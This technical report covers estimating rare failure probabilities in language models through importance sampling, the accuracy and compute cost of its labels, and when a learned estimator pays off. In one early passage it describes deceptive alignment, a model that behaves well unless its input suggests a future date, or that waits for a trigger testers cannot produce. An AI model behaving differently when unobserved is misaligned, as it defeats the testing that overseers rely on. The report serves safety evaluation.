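# Learned Estimators of Rare-Event Probabilities and the Amortization Argument for Them

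## Why learn an estimate that sampling can already supply

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine-learning model shows a specified behavior, usually a failure, that is so rare that random testing would almost never find it. For example, a language model that gives dangerous instructions once in a hundred million conversations will usually show no failures in a test of ordinary size. Importance sampling, an old statistical method, makes the rare event more common in the test and then corrects the estimate for that change. It often works, but the tester must repeat it for each new model, kind of input or behavior. The alternative is to save the resulting estimates and train a second model on them, one that takes a description of a new case and immediately returns a probability. The value of this second model is less obvious than it may seem, because its training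 data come from the procedure it would replace.

### The probability and the failure of random sampling

The formal statement for language models comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, work done at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley. It has three ingredients: a model $M$ that maps inputs to outputs, a distribution $D$ over inputs, and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the output. The quantity wanted is

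$$\mu = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\right],$$

and the event $C(M(x)) = 1$ is the target behavior. In Wu and Hilton's experiments $C$ asks only whether the model's top-ranked next token (a word or word fragment) is one particular token. But $C$ can be anything a computer can check. They suggest formalizing "writes buggy code" by handing the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code has bugs, and looking at whether the reply ends in YES.

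Their $M$ is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the input. Other work, such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), fixes the prompt and lets the model's own randomness vary the output. The same formula covers both cases because one can treat the random bits as part of the input, as Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation*.

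The obvious way to estimate $\mu$ is to draw $n$ inputs from $D$, run the model on each and report the fraction that show the behavior. This works if $\mu$ is well above $1/n$. If $\mu$ is far below $1/n$, the chance of seeing even one hit is about $n\mu$, and the estimate is almost always zero. With a million runs, a behavior with probability $10^{-10}$ turns up in about one test out of ten thousand, and a behavior with probability $10^{-20}$ in about one out of a hundred trillion. Nearly every test gives zero for both, so it can't distinguish them, even though the first is ten billion times as common as the second. A test that does get a hit at $10^{-10}$ gives an estimate of one in a million, which is ten thousand times too high.

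A million runs without a hit make any probability above about three in a million implausible, but they don't show how far below that line the true probability lies. Estimating it by sampling can take far more runs. With $n$ runs and a true probability of $\mu$, the relative error of the sample average is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$, so getting within ten percent takes about $100/\mu$ runs, or a trillion when $\mu = 10^{-10}$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an extreme case: telling $2^{-256}$ from $2^{-512}$ by sampling would take about $2^{256}$ draws, which is infeasible for any computer.

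### Why anyone wants numbers this small

One reason is that a model may handle far more inputs in deployment than it did in training or testing. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which produces one harmful answer a day on average. They also show that models that pass ordinary tests can still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

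Hilton's first reason is distribution shift. A failure that is very rare on the inputs a developer tests can become common on the inputs users send, especially when some users look for it, as people who write jailbreak prompts do. The tiny probability then matters more as a sign that the failure can happen than as a forecast of how often it will.

The hardest case is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while the evidence suggests it is being tested. Hilton's example is a model that acts normally unless its input implies that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some news articles, but a capable model would probably catch the inconsistencies. So the tester instead fills in the president's name and many other details at random, hoping that a minute fraction of the resulting inputs is convincing. No feasible number of samples would include a convincing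 input, but the probability of bad behavior on that distribution is above zero, and a good enough estimate would reveal it. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that a deceptive system might be waiting for one particular input that the testers do not know about or cannot produce, in which case no estimate on their distribution will help.

The number of estimates needed also depends on how they will be used. A single audit before release needs a handful. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to train a model against the estimated probability of catastrophe until that estimate is acceptably small. The model changes at every training step, so earlier estimates soon go out of date and training needs thousands of them or more. ARC hopes to supply these with mechanistic estimators, which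 deduce a probability from the network's weights and need no labels. Any other method would have to supply just as many, and this is the best reason to want estimates that take little compute.

### Importance sampling, with numbers

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ under $D$, and let $q$ be any other distribution over inputs, called the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ inside the sum gives

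$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,C(M(x)) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

The tester can draw inputs from $q$ instead of $D$ and still get the right average for $D$ by counting each hit as $p(x)/q(x)$ rather than 1. This only requires $q$ to give some probability to every input that shows the behavior and can occur under $D$.

Suppose a network reads three tokens, each drawn independently, and each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being "zebra". Suppose it shows the target behavior only when all three are "zebra". Then $\mu = 10^{-9}$. For the proposal, raise the chance of "zebra" to one half in every position and scale the other tokens down to fill the remaining half. Three zebras now come up one time in eight, and each time they do the weight is

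$$\frac{10^{-9}}{1/8} = 8 \times 10^{-9}.$$

If 104 of 800 inputs drawn from the proposal are hits, the estimate is $104 \times 8 \times 10^{-9} / 800 = 1.04 \times 10^{-9}$, which is off by four percent. The typical error at this sample size is about nine percent, and random sampling would need over a hundred billion draws to match it.

This was easy because the trigger in the example was known. With a real network, somebody has to find a good proposal, whether by following gradients, steering the model's internal activations or retraining a copy of it to misbehave. The ideal proposal draws only inputs that show the behavior, in proportion to their probability under $D$. Every draw then has a weight of exactly $\mu$, so a single draw would be enough to find $\mu$, but writing down that proposal requires already knowing $\mu$.

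### Labels, and what the second model takes in

In this report, a case is a combination of a model, an input distribution and a behavior. A label is a probability estimate for one case, and the label generator is the procedure that produced it, usually importance sampling. A learned estimator is a model trained on many labeled cases to output the probability for a new case without running the label generator.

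The designer of a learned estimator must decide how to represent each case as input. If only the behavior varies, a description of the behavior may be enough, such as the identity of the target token. If the prompts vary, the estimator can take the prompt as input. If the model under test varies, the input must include some information about that model, such as its weights, its activations on a sample of ordinary inputs, or a much cruder description.

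*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used an early, crude method related to this idea. It tested simulated agents that drove a car or kept a humanoid body standing. It trained a network to predict the chance of failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, and some information about the agent. In the simplest version, that information was only how far along in training the agent was. The training labels were raw outcomes, fail or no fail, rather than probabilities, and the predictor guided importance sampling rather than replacing it.

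Wu and Hilton's simplest baseline is closer to the definition, though they do not present it as a learned estimator. It takes the mean and standard deviation, over ordinary inputs, of the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and converts them into a probability using a formula with four adjustable constants. Wu and Hilton fitted these constants to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The baseline did barely better than giving every token the same best constant estimate. Because it uses only two summary statistics and four constants, the result is little evidence of what a large network with richer inputs could do. The fitting also required true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton obtained by running each of their small models on $2^{32}$ (about four billion) random inputs per distribution. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models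 with Proper Evaluation*, object to a related step, the calibration of every method's outputs against known probabilities, because these would generally not be available in deployment.

### The dilemma

That objection is half of a more general problem. An estimator can't be trained without labels, but anyone who can produce the labels already has the answers, so it is unclear what training adds.

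Ordinary sampling supplies few examples of a rare event from which to train an estimator. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) considered training a model to score how close a partly written output is to a rare event. Because ordinary runs produce only one example of the event per $1/\mu$ attempts, they called training the scorer "a difficult rare-event problem in its own right". Their scorer was meant to guide a sampler, not to report final probabilities, but a model trained to report them would face the same shortage. Uesato and colleagues had already encountered this problem with a humanoid agent that, after 300,000 training episodes, fell only once in 110,000 episodes. They judged that a usable predictor would need significantly more than 300,000 further episodes, so they trained it on the failures of earlier, less capable versions of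 the agent.

Importance sampling is another way to deal with the rarity of hits, since they are common under a good proposal. But each label is then already an estimate of the probability for that case, so anyone who wants that probability can use the label directly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that methods of this kind typically have to learn the proposal distribution first. A learned estimator adds a second round of training and its own errors.

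So the case for training an estimator has to rest on a benefit the labels do not already provide. There are three possible benefits, independent enough that one could be real even if the others are not.

The simplest reason to learn an estimator is to save compute. Generating the labels and training the estimator takes compute once, and each estimate after that takes almost none. This is amortization, and it can save compute overall only if enough estimates are needed. A developer who needs only twenty is better off running the sampler twenty times, but one who needs a new estimate at every step of a training run could save compute by learning the estimator.

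A more ambitious hope is that the estimator will generalize, giving good answers for cases on which nobody ran the sampler, and perhaps even for cases on which the sampler would have failed. Uesato and colleagues relied on something like this when they used failures from weaker agents. They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the agent of interest fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures.

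The remaining possible reason to learn an estimator is that sampled estimates are noisy. An importance sampling estimate from a limited number of samples can easily be off by a factor of several. If the errors on different cases are independent and centered on the truth, a model trained on thousands of these estimates can average out much of the noise and come closer to the true probabilities than the individual estimates do. Learning would then be justified even for the cases in the training set.

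All three depend on the labels being right on average in practice, not only in theory. The zebra network shows how this can fail. Suppose it has a second trigger and also misbehaves whenever the first token is "quagga", a word with probability $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The true probability is now $4 \times 10^{-9}$. The proposal still favors zebras and makes "quagga" about half as likely as before, so only about one in 800,000 runs of 800 draws contains it. In all the other runs, the estimate is near $10^{-9}$, a quarter of the true value, and the hits agree so well with one another that nothing looks wrong. The method is still mathematically unbiased, but only because the estimate averages about 1/400 in the rare runs that contain "quagga".

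The quagga inputs are a blind spot, a part of the true probability that the label generator almost never reaches within its budget. Averaging does not help, because the labels are all too low. An estimator trained on a thousand such labels learns $10^{-9}$ very precisely and repeats the omission on new cases. Blind spots also occur outside toy networks. Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest targets in Wu and Hilton's setting, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Such underestimates can let an unsafe model through.

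## Importance sampling as a source of training labels

Anyone training an estimator on the output of importance sampling first needs to know how accurate the labels are and how much compute each one takes. Wu and Hilton's experiment, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, provides the most detailed evidence on both. It includes reference probabilities down to about one in a billion for thousands of cases, which most later work lacks. The models are small and the behavior is very simple, so the results are probably closer to a best case than to what a safety audit would encounter.

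### The experiment

Wu and Hilton tested three transformer language models with one, two and four layers and a shared vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They wrote eight input distributions, each of which produces inputs of 21 to 34 tokens and draws every token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces fragments of Python code that always end in a colon. The most structured, called icl, pairs letters with random words ("A for American R for Return") and ends with a random letter followed by "for". Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and got similar results when they ran the finished versions on the other four.

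For each of the 24 pairs of model and distribution, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ random inputs and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked 256 tokens per pair at random from those with a measured probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Two pairs had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so the experiment covers 5,926 cases in all.

The reference values are also estimated from samples, and the lowest ones are imprecise. A token with probability $10^{-5}$ appears about 43,000 times in $2^{32}$ runs, which gives a typical error of half a percent. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times, which gives a typical error of nearly 50 percent. Some tokens at the bottom of the range are also included only by chance. A token with a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ has about a one in fifteen chance of appearing at least five times, the minimum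 for inclusion. Some of the apparent underestimation at the bottom of the range is therefore error in the reference values.

Each estimation method then had about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls per token. With that many calls, random sampling would miss most of these tokens.

### Reweighting one token at a time

The simpler of the two importance sampling methods is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). Its proposal distribution still draws each position independently, but it changes the odds of each token at each position:

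$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right).$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$. The score $s_i(v)$ estimates how much placing $v$ there would raise the target token's logit, the number the model uses to rank candidates for the next token. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the proposal favors high-scoring tokens.

The scores come from gradients. One backward pass through the network gives a linear guess, for every position and every token in the vocabulary at once, at how the target's logit would change after a swap. The guess depends on the rest of the input, so the method averages it over inputs drawn from the proposal. But the proposal itself depends on the scores, so ITGIS has to build the two up together:

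1. Set all scores to zero, which makes the first proposal the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and run the model forward and backward on each.
3. Compute an importance sampling estimate from these 256 inputs.
4. Average their gradients into the scores, giving each earlier batch 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, and update the proposal.

After 256 batches, the method reports the mean of the 256 estimates. Each batch's proposal depends only on earlier batches, so the estimates and their mean are correct on average. In a typical run the result is still somewhat low, because the early proposals are poor and their samples usually miss the rare event. If the first 64 batches give zeros and the rest are accurate, the reported value is a quarter too low.

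ITGIS has a larger weakness with combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that gives the target a high logit only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Averaged over many inputs, no single token looks especially helpful in either position, so the scores are nearly equal across tokens. Even with perfect information, a proposal that draws the two tokens independently cannot favor matching pairs in general.

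### Walking through the space of inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by scoring the whole input. With $M_t(x)$ for the target's logit on input $x$, its proposal is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z$ exactly would mean running the model on every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this with a random walk that needs only the ratio of $q$ at two inputs, in which $Z$ cancels.

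At each step the walk picks a random position in the current input $x$, uses the gradient there to draw a promising replacement token, and so arrives at a candidate $x'$. It moves to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

$$r = \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)}$$

and $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of suggesting $x'$ from $x$. Otherwise it stays where it is. In the long run the walk visits each input in proportion to $q$. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks side by side, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048, which gives 65,536 inputs.

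Each hit has weight $p(x)/q(x) = Z e^{-M_t(x)/T}$, so $Z$ is still necessary at the end, and the method estimates it from the same inputs. Writing $C_j$ for 1 if input $x_j$ puts the target on top and 0 otherwise, the estimate comes to

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}\,C_j}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}.$$

The MHIS estimate is a ratio of two noisy sums, so it is biased, though the bias vanishes as the walk gets longer. The denominator also depends heavily on inputs with a low target logit, which the walk tends to avoid. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated $Z$ made little difference, because most of the error came from other steps. Still, averaging out label noise assumes unbiased labels, and MHIS labels are only approximately unbiased.

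### How accurate the labels are

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss, $\mu/\hat\mu - \ln(\mu/\hat\mu) - 1$. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" gives every token the same estimate and stands in for random sampling. The Gaussian baseline and Quadratic Logit Decomposition extrapolate from ordinary runs without looking for inputs that trigger the behavior.

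| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat the alternatives at every size, but ITGIS gets worse as the models get deeper and MHIS does not. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. MHIS uses 50% more calls than ITGIS at every size, so the extra calls can't explain why their ranking reverses.

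Results on the icl distribution support the paper's explanation. A good continuation there depends on a combination of tokens, because the last letter has to be matched to an earlier one. ITGIS does better on icl with the one-layer model (0.80 against 1.23), and MHIS does far better with the four-layer model (0.55 against 2.30). However, icl alone accounts for about half of MHIS's average lead at four layers, and ITGIS still does better on three of the eight distributions at that size. Results from three small models also don't justify assuming that MHIS stays accurate in a model with a hundred layers.

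For training labels, the size of a typical error matters more than the ranking of the methods. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, which can be converted into the factor by which a typical estimate is off. For ITGIS, this factor is about 4.4 with one layer and 7.5 with four. For MHIS it is between 5 and 6 at all three model sizes, and for the best constant it is 13 or 14. The labels are therefore informative, but an individual label can easily be five times too high or too low.

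Even these figures overstate the accuracy of the raw estimates. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton passed every estimate $x$ through a correction $ax^c + b$, with the three constants chosen to minimize the loss against the reference probabilities. The constant $b$ replaces estimates of zero, which would otherwise have infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu object to this calibration. For a new model, one could instead fit the correction on more common behaviors, whose probabilities can be measured with a modest amount of random sampling. Wu and Hilton chose the temperature $T$ in this way, using tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. But a correction fitted to tokens in that range may not hold for tokens ten thousand times rarer.

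### The price of a label

Both importance sampling methods need separate samples for each target token, so the budget of $2^{16}$ calls applies to each token. Labeling 256 tokens with ITGIS therefore takes $2^{24}$ calls, or about 17 million, which is 1/256 of the reference run. Labeling all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary would take about 3.2 billion calls, nearly three quarters of the reference run.

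The actual compute needed is higher. MHIS makes 98,304 calls per token, counting the steps it discards, so labeling the whole vocabulary would take 4.7 billion calls, more than the reference run. Both methods also need backward passes, and by the usual rule of thumb a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. On that assumption, ITGIS uses as much compute as the reference run after labeling about 22,000 tokens, and MHIS after about 15,000.

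Tuning also takes compute. For each method, model and distribution, Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures on 100 tokens. At the full ITGIS budget, this takes 59 million calls, three and a half times as many as labeling the 256 target tokens. A workshop poster, *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, proposes a delayed-acceptance version of MHIS. In general, delayed acceptance saves compute by using a quick test to reject bad moves before running the full calculation.

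The comparison with the reference run matters because one random-sampling run labels every token at once. Each output counts toward whichever token the model ranked highest, and a tester who stores the outputs can check them later for behaviors nobody had thought of. Importance samples can also be reused, since the weight $p(x)/q(x)$ does not depend on the behavior. But a proposal designed for one token rarely samples the inputs that produce another, so its estimates for other tokens would usually be very poor.

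In this experiment, random sampling would have been the better way to label most of the vocabulary. It would have taken fewer calls and produced more accurate labels, with an error of around 50 percent at $10^{-9}$ instead of a factor of five. Importance sampling is better when only a few behaviors matter or when the behaviors are much rarer. At $10^{-12}$, random sampling would need about four trillion calls to keep the error around 50 percent, while importance sampling might not need many more calls than it does at $10^{-9}$ if the search still finds hits.

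A single random sampling run can estimate the probabilities of many behaviors, but each new model or input distribution needs its own run. The 24 reference runs in the experiment took about 103 billion calls in total. A learned estimator can therefore save more computation when it covers many prompts or models than when it only predicts probabilities for different tokens, which can all share one run.

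### What the methods of 2026 add

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. They sample answers from a copy of the model altered to be less safe, then reweight them. They tune this copy on a tenth of their requests and use it for all 313, so the work of tuning is spread over many requests. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability around $10^{-4}$.

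Importance sampling pairs a prompt with a probability, the kind of label a safety audit would want. Angell and colleagues have already estimated the risk for 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. One rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4, a small open model, from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. Only the larger estimate is easy to check by sampling. Their reference values come from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is too few to confirm anything far below $10^{-4}$.

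Errors by the automated judge that classifies answers as harmful also limit how accurate the labels can be. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, even a perfect estimate of how often it flags an answer will not fall much below $10^{-4}$, however safe the model is.

A less safe copy of the model can also supply estimates without reweighting. The tester blends the two models' next-token scores in different proportions, measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, another small open model, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the blend approaches the original. Among requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100, this extrapolation identified those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. It did so as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many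 responses.

That test measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, not whether its probabilities are accurate, so the output is safer to use as a ranking than as a numerical label. The straight line has been observed but is not guaranteed to hold. It would be misleading if the original model could fail in a way that the less safe copy cannot, because mixing in more of the copy would not make that failure more common.

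Yang and colleagues study much rarer events, more than 300 of them, with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$ and independent reference values for all. They also work with a fixed prompt, but retrain a copy of the model to make each event more common. On the events they could verify best, with probabilities from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$, the average gain over random sampling was more than 800-fold after accounting for training the copy. For GPT-2, a small older model, an estimate takes 128 samples once the copy is trained. For events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, 95 percent of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average.

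Most of the compute for each label goes into retraining, because a training set needs many different events and each one requires its own retrained copy. The figure of 128 samples understates this compute because it applies only to repeated estimates of the same event.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain, a factor of $10^8$, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They study an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and they estimate the distribution of reading difficulty across its continuations of one fixed opening. Their sampler cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias toward unusually difficult text. They repeat this with different strengths of bias and combine all the samples into one distribution curve.

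In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues base the factor of $10^8$ on sample counts. They estimated probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from about $10^6$ samples, while random sampling would need about $10^{14}$ to expect one hit. The factor does not measure accuracy, and it automatically grows as the estimated probabilities get smaller. The paper reports about eight million generated stories, which would make the factor closer to $10^7$. With the same amount of computation, random sampling produced no stories in much of the tail, so the estimates there have no independent check. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, and they conclude only that the order of magnitude is likely right.

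Yang and colleagues tried the same approach on events with known probabilities and got no hits for events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to the method's small local edits, which rarely reach isolated kinds of failure. The two results are compatible, because reading difficulty changes gradually and so gives the sampler a signal to follow, while a yes-or-no failure often does not. For a behavior with a smooth score, one run gives a label for every threshold on that score, so each label takes very little compute. For other behaviors, someone first has to devise a score that rises as the failure gets closer.

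Several other 2026 methods also break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this for a distribution of prompts, using steps of increasing severity. If one sample in ten passes each step, nine steps reach a probability of $10^{-9}$, and at a thousand samples per step the total is 9,000. Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to partly written answers. They sample only from the original model, so there is no proposal to train, and they keep shifting their samples toward beginnings that look more likely to end in the rare event. Both methods output a probability that could serve as a training label.

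Parulekar and Liu use such a chain in Wu and Hilton's own setting, but search over the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. This produces fewer zero estimates, which are the least useful labels. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, their method beats Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. However, the method draws activations from a smooth distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and where that distribution is wrong in the tail, taking more samples does not correct the estimates.

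## When training an estimator costs less than computing each answer

A short calculation that researchers in other fields already use shows how many answers an estimator must give before it saves any compute.

### Where the idea comes from

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, applied the word "amortized" to probabilistic inference, the task of working out hidden causes from observations. A robot has to solve many similar inference problems, so they proposed doing part of the work in advance and reusing it for each new observation. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that the brain works this way too. They called most inference algorithms memoryless because they do as much work on a repeated query as on a new one. In one of their experiments, people answered a complex question about disloyal army officers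 faster after answering a simpler question that formed part of it.

In machine learning, the best-known example is the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each data point by a few hidden variables. Traditional methods found those variables by running a separate optimization for every data point. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* introduced the design in 2013 and trained a single network, the encoder, to produce them in one pass. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) timed a trained encoder on a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits. The encoder took 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds.

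That comparison leaves out the compute used for training. The encoder also has an advantage over an estimator of rare failures because it needs no labels. A formula scores any answer the encoder proposes, so training can improve the score directly without anyone solving cases first. The nearest equivalent for a rare behavior would be to score predicted probabilities against raw outcomes, but the behavior occurs too rarely for that to work.

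### The break-even count

Suppose a developer wants $K$ answers. Computing each one directly costs $K c_{\text{direct}}$. Training an estimator on $N$ labeled cases and then querying it costs $N c_{\text{label}} + c_{\text{train}} + K c_{\text{query}}$. If both routes give equally accurate answers, they cost the same when $K$ equals the break-even count

$$K^* = \frac{N\,c_{\text{label}} + c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{direct}} - c_{\text{query}}}.$$

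This worked example measures compute in forward passes of the model under test and assumes that a direct answer takes 65,536 passes, the budget in Wu and Hilton's experiment. A 2026 contest on estimating the behavior of small networks had about the same budget. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, entrants could use $2^{41}$ operations on each network, and one forward pass through a network of that size takes about $2^{25}$. The contest and the experiment both come from ARC, so the match reflects one group's convention.

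The other numbers are only illustrative. Let a query cost 100 passes, let there be 10,000 labeled cases, and let training cost $10^8$ passes. If one training step on a case costs three times as much as a query, that pays for going through the 10,000 cases about 33 times. With labels at the full price of a direct answer,

$$K^* = \frac{10{,}000 \times 65{,}536 + 10^8}{65{,}536 - 100} \approx 11{,}500.$$

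If each label takes a hundredth of that compute, $K^*$ falls to about 1,630. The table gives the total compute for each approach in millions of forward passes.

| Answers needed | Direct | Estimator, full-price labels | Estimator, labels at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 | 755 | 107 |
| 10,000 | 655 | 756 | 108 |
| 100,000 | 6,554 | 765 | 117 |

When each label takes as much compute as a direct answer, the break-even count is always larger than the number of training cases. Labeling $N$ cases takes as much compute as answering $N$ queries directly, and training the estimator adds to that. This remains true when direct answers take more compute, because the labels do too.

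The break-even point depends on whether the labeled answers were needed anyway. If the developer needed the probabilities of all 10,000 training cases, the labels required no extra computation, and the estimator only has to save the $10^8$ passes used in training, which takes about 1,530 further cases. If the training cases are old versions of a model that nobody will use, the estimator has to answer 11,500 new cases to break even.

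If each label takes a hundredth of the compute, the break-even count is well below 10,000. Training can then save compute even if the estimator is used only on the cases in its training set, provided that it can turn rough labels into accurate answers, which the next section examines. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) found similar savings in a different task, estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. They trained a network on rough estimates for the same examples they wanted to score. This was generally more efficient than scoring each example separately once there were more than about a thousand. In the worked example, reducing the compute per label further would help little, because training would still need 1,530 answers to break even if the labels took no compute at all.

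### Break-even counts in other fields

Published break-even counts range from a few datasets to hundreds of thousands of batches. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, a 2022 review of Bayesian modeling, cites one comparison in which a neural method broke even after five datasets or fewer, and another in which it took dozens. In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which infers the parameters of random graphs, training took 38.85 minutes and the network then handled 500 graphs in under a second. The conventional sampler took 33.43 minutes for the same 500, or about four seconds each, so the break-even count is about 580 graphs. *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses a formula of the same form for a method that adds 3.4 hours of training and saves about 27 milliseconds per batch of data, so it breaks even after 453,000 batches.

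The training data in the graph example also took very little compute to label. Each of the 480,000 simulated datasets came with the right answer, because the simulation starts by choosing the parameters. A tester can't choose a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ and then generate a realistic language model that has it.

*Learning Moment Maps for Continuous-Time Markov Chains under Monte Carlo Noise* (Pratt and Feldman, 2026) provides a closer parallel. Its training labels are averages over simulations, so like importance sampling labels, they take compute to produce and contain sampling noise. The simulations model influenza spreading through a school of 766 people, where infections and recoveries happen at random times. Each case is a pair of numbers that set how fast people infect each other and how fast they recover. One network predicts the average number of infected people at 13 points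 in time, and a second predicts the covariance, which describes how the numbers at those times vary together.

Pratt and Feldman measure computation by the number of simulated outbreaks. They fix a training budget of $B$ outbreaks and simulate $M$ for each of $N$ cases, so $B = MN$. They count no further computation for answers after training. Directly simulating $K$ cases with $M$ outbreaks each takes $MK$ outbreaks, regardless of how many cases came before.

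As the training budget rose from about a hundred simulated outbreaks to about ten million, the network's average error on 1,000 test cases fell from 14.9 to 1.9 percent for the mean and from 47.9 to 2.6 percent for the covariance. These errors do not depend on how many questions the network answers, whereas direct simulation with a fixed total budget becomes less accurate as the number of questions grows. If 90,000 outbreaks are divided among 400 questions, each question gets 225, but with 10,000 questions each gets 9. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so the typical error is five times as large with 10,000 questions.

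Pratt and Feldman ran the comparison for 400 and 800 questions and projected the computation direct simulation would need for 10,000. With few questions the two approaches can reach similar accuracy, particularly for the mean, and the network gains the advantage as the number grows. They don't state the exact number of questions at which the network starts to need less computation, and this break-even number depends on the accuracy required. With about 90,000 outbreaks, the network's error for the mean is 3.3 percent, and roughly ten times as many outbreaks only reduce it to 2.2 percent. Direct simulation can make the same improvement with 2.2 times as many outbreaks per question, so requiring the better accuracy raises the break-even number by a factor of four to five. If the network's error stops falling, which Pratt and Feldman say may happen, only direct simulation can get below that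 level, no matter how many answers the developer needs.

Their accounting favors the network somewhat. They compare only near-optimal splits of the budget between cases and simulations. They found these by training networks on many different splits, and the budget doesn't include that search. The task is also much easier than predicting rare failures, because the answer depends on only two numbers and every simulated outbreak helps estimate it.

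### When the answers are not equally accurate

The break-even formula assumes that the learned estimator is as accurate as direct computation, but learned methods are often less accurate. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes the usual trade-off as one between near-instant answers with limited reliability on any one dataset and reliable answers that take a lot of computation. If the estimator in the worked example is only as accurate as importance sampling with a tenth of the budget, it should be compared with a direct answer that takes 6,554 passes. The break-even count with full-budget labels then rises from 11,500 to about 117,000.

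Which estimator is more accurate also depends on which errors matter. Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking of their method and Quadratic Logit Decomposition can reverse when the score penalizes underestimates heavily, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate. A learned estimator could likewise match importance sampling on an average score but be worse at what an auditor cares about, such as never calling a dangerous model safe.

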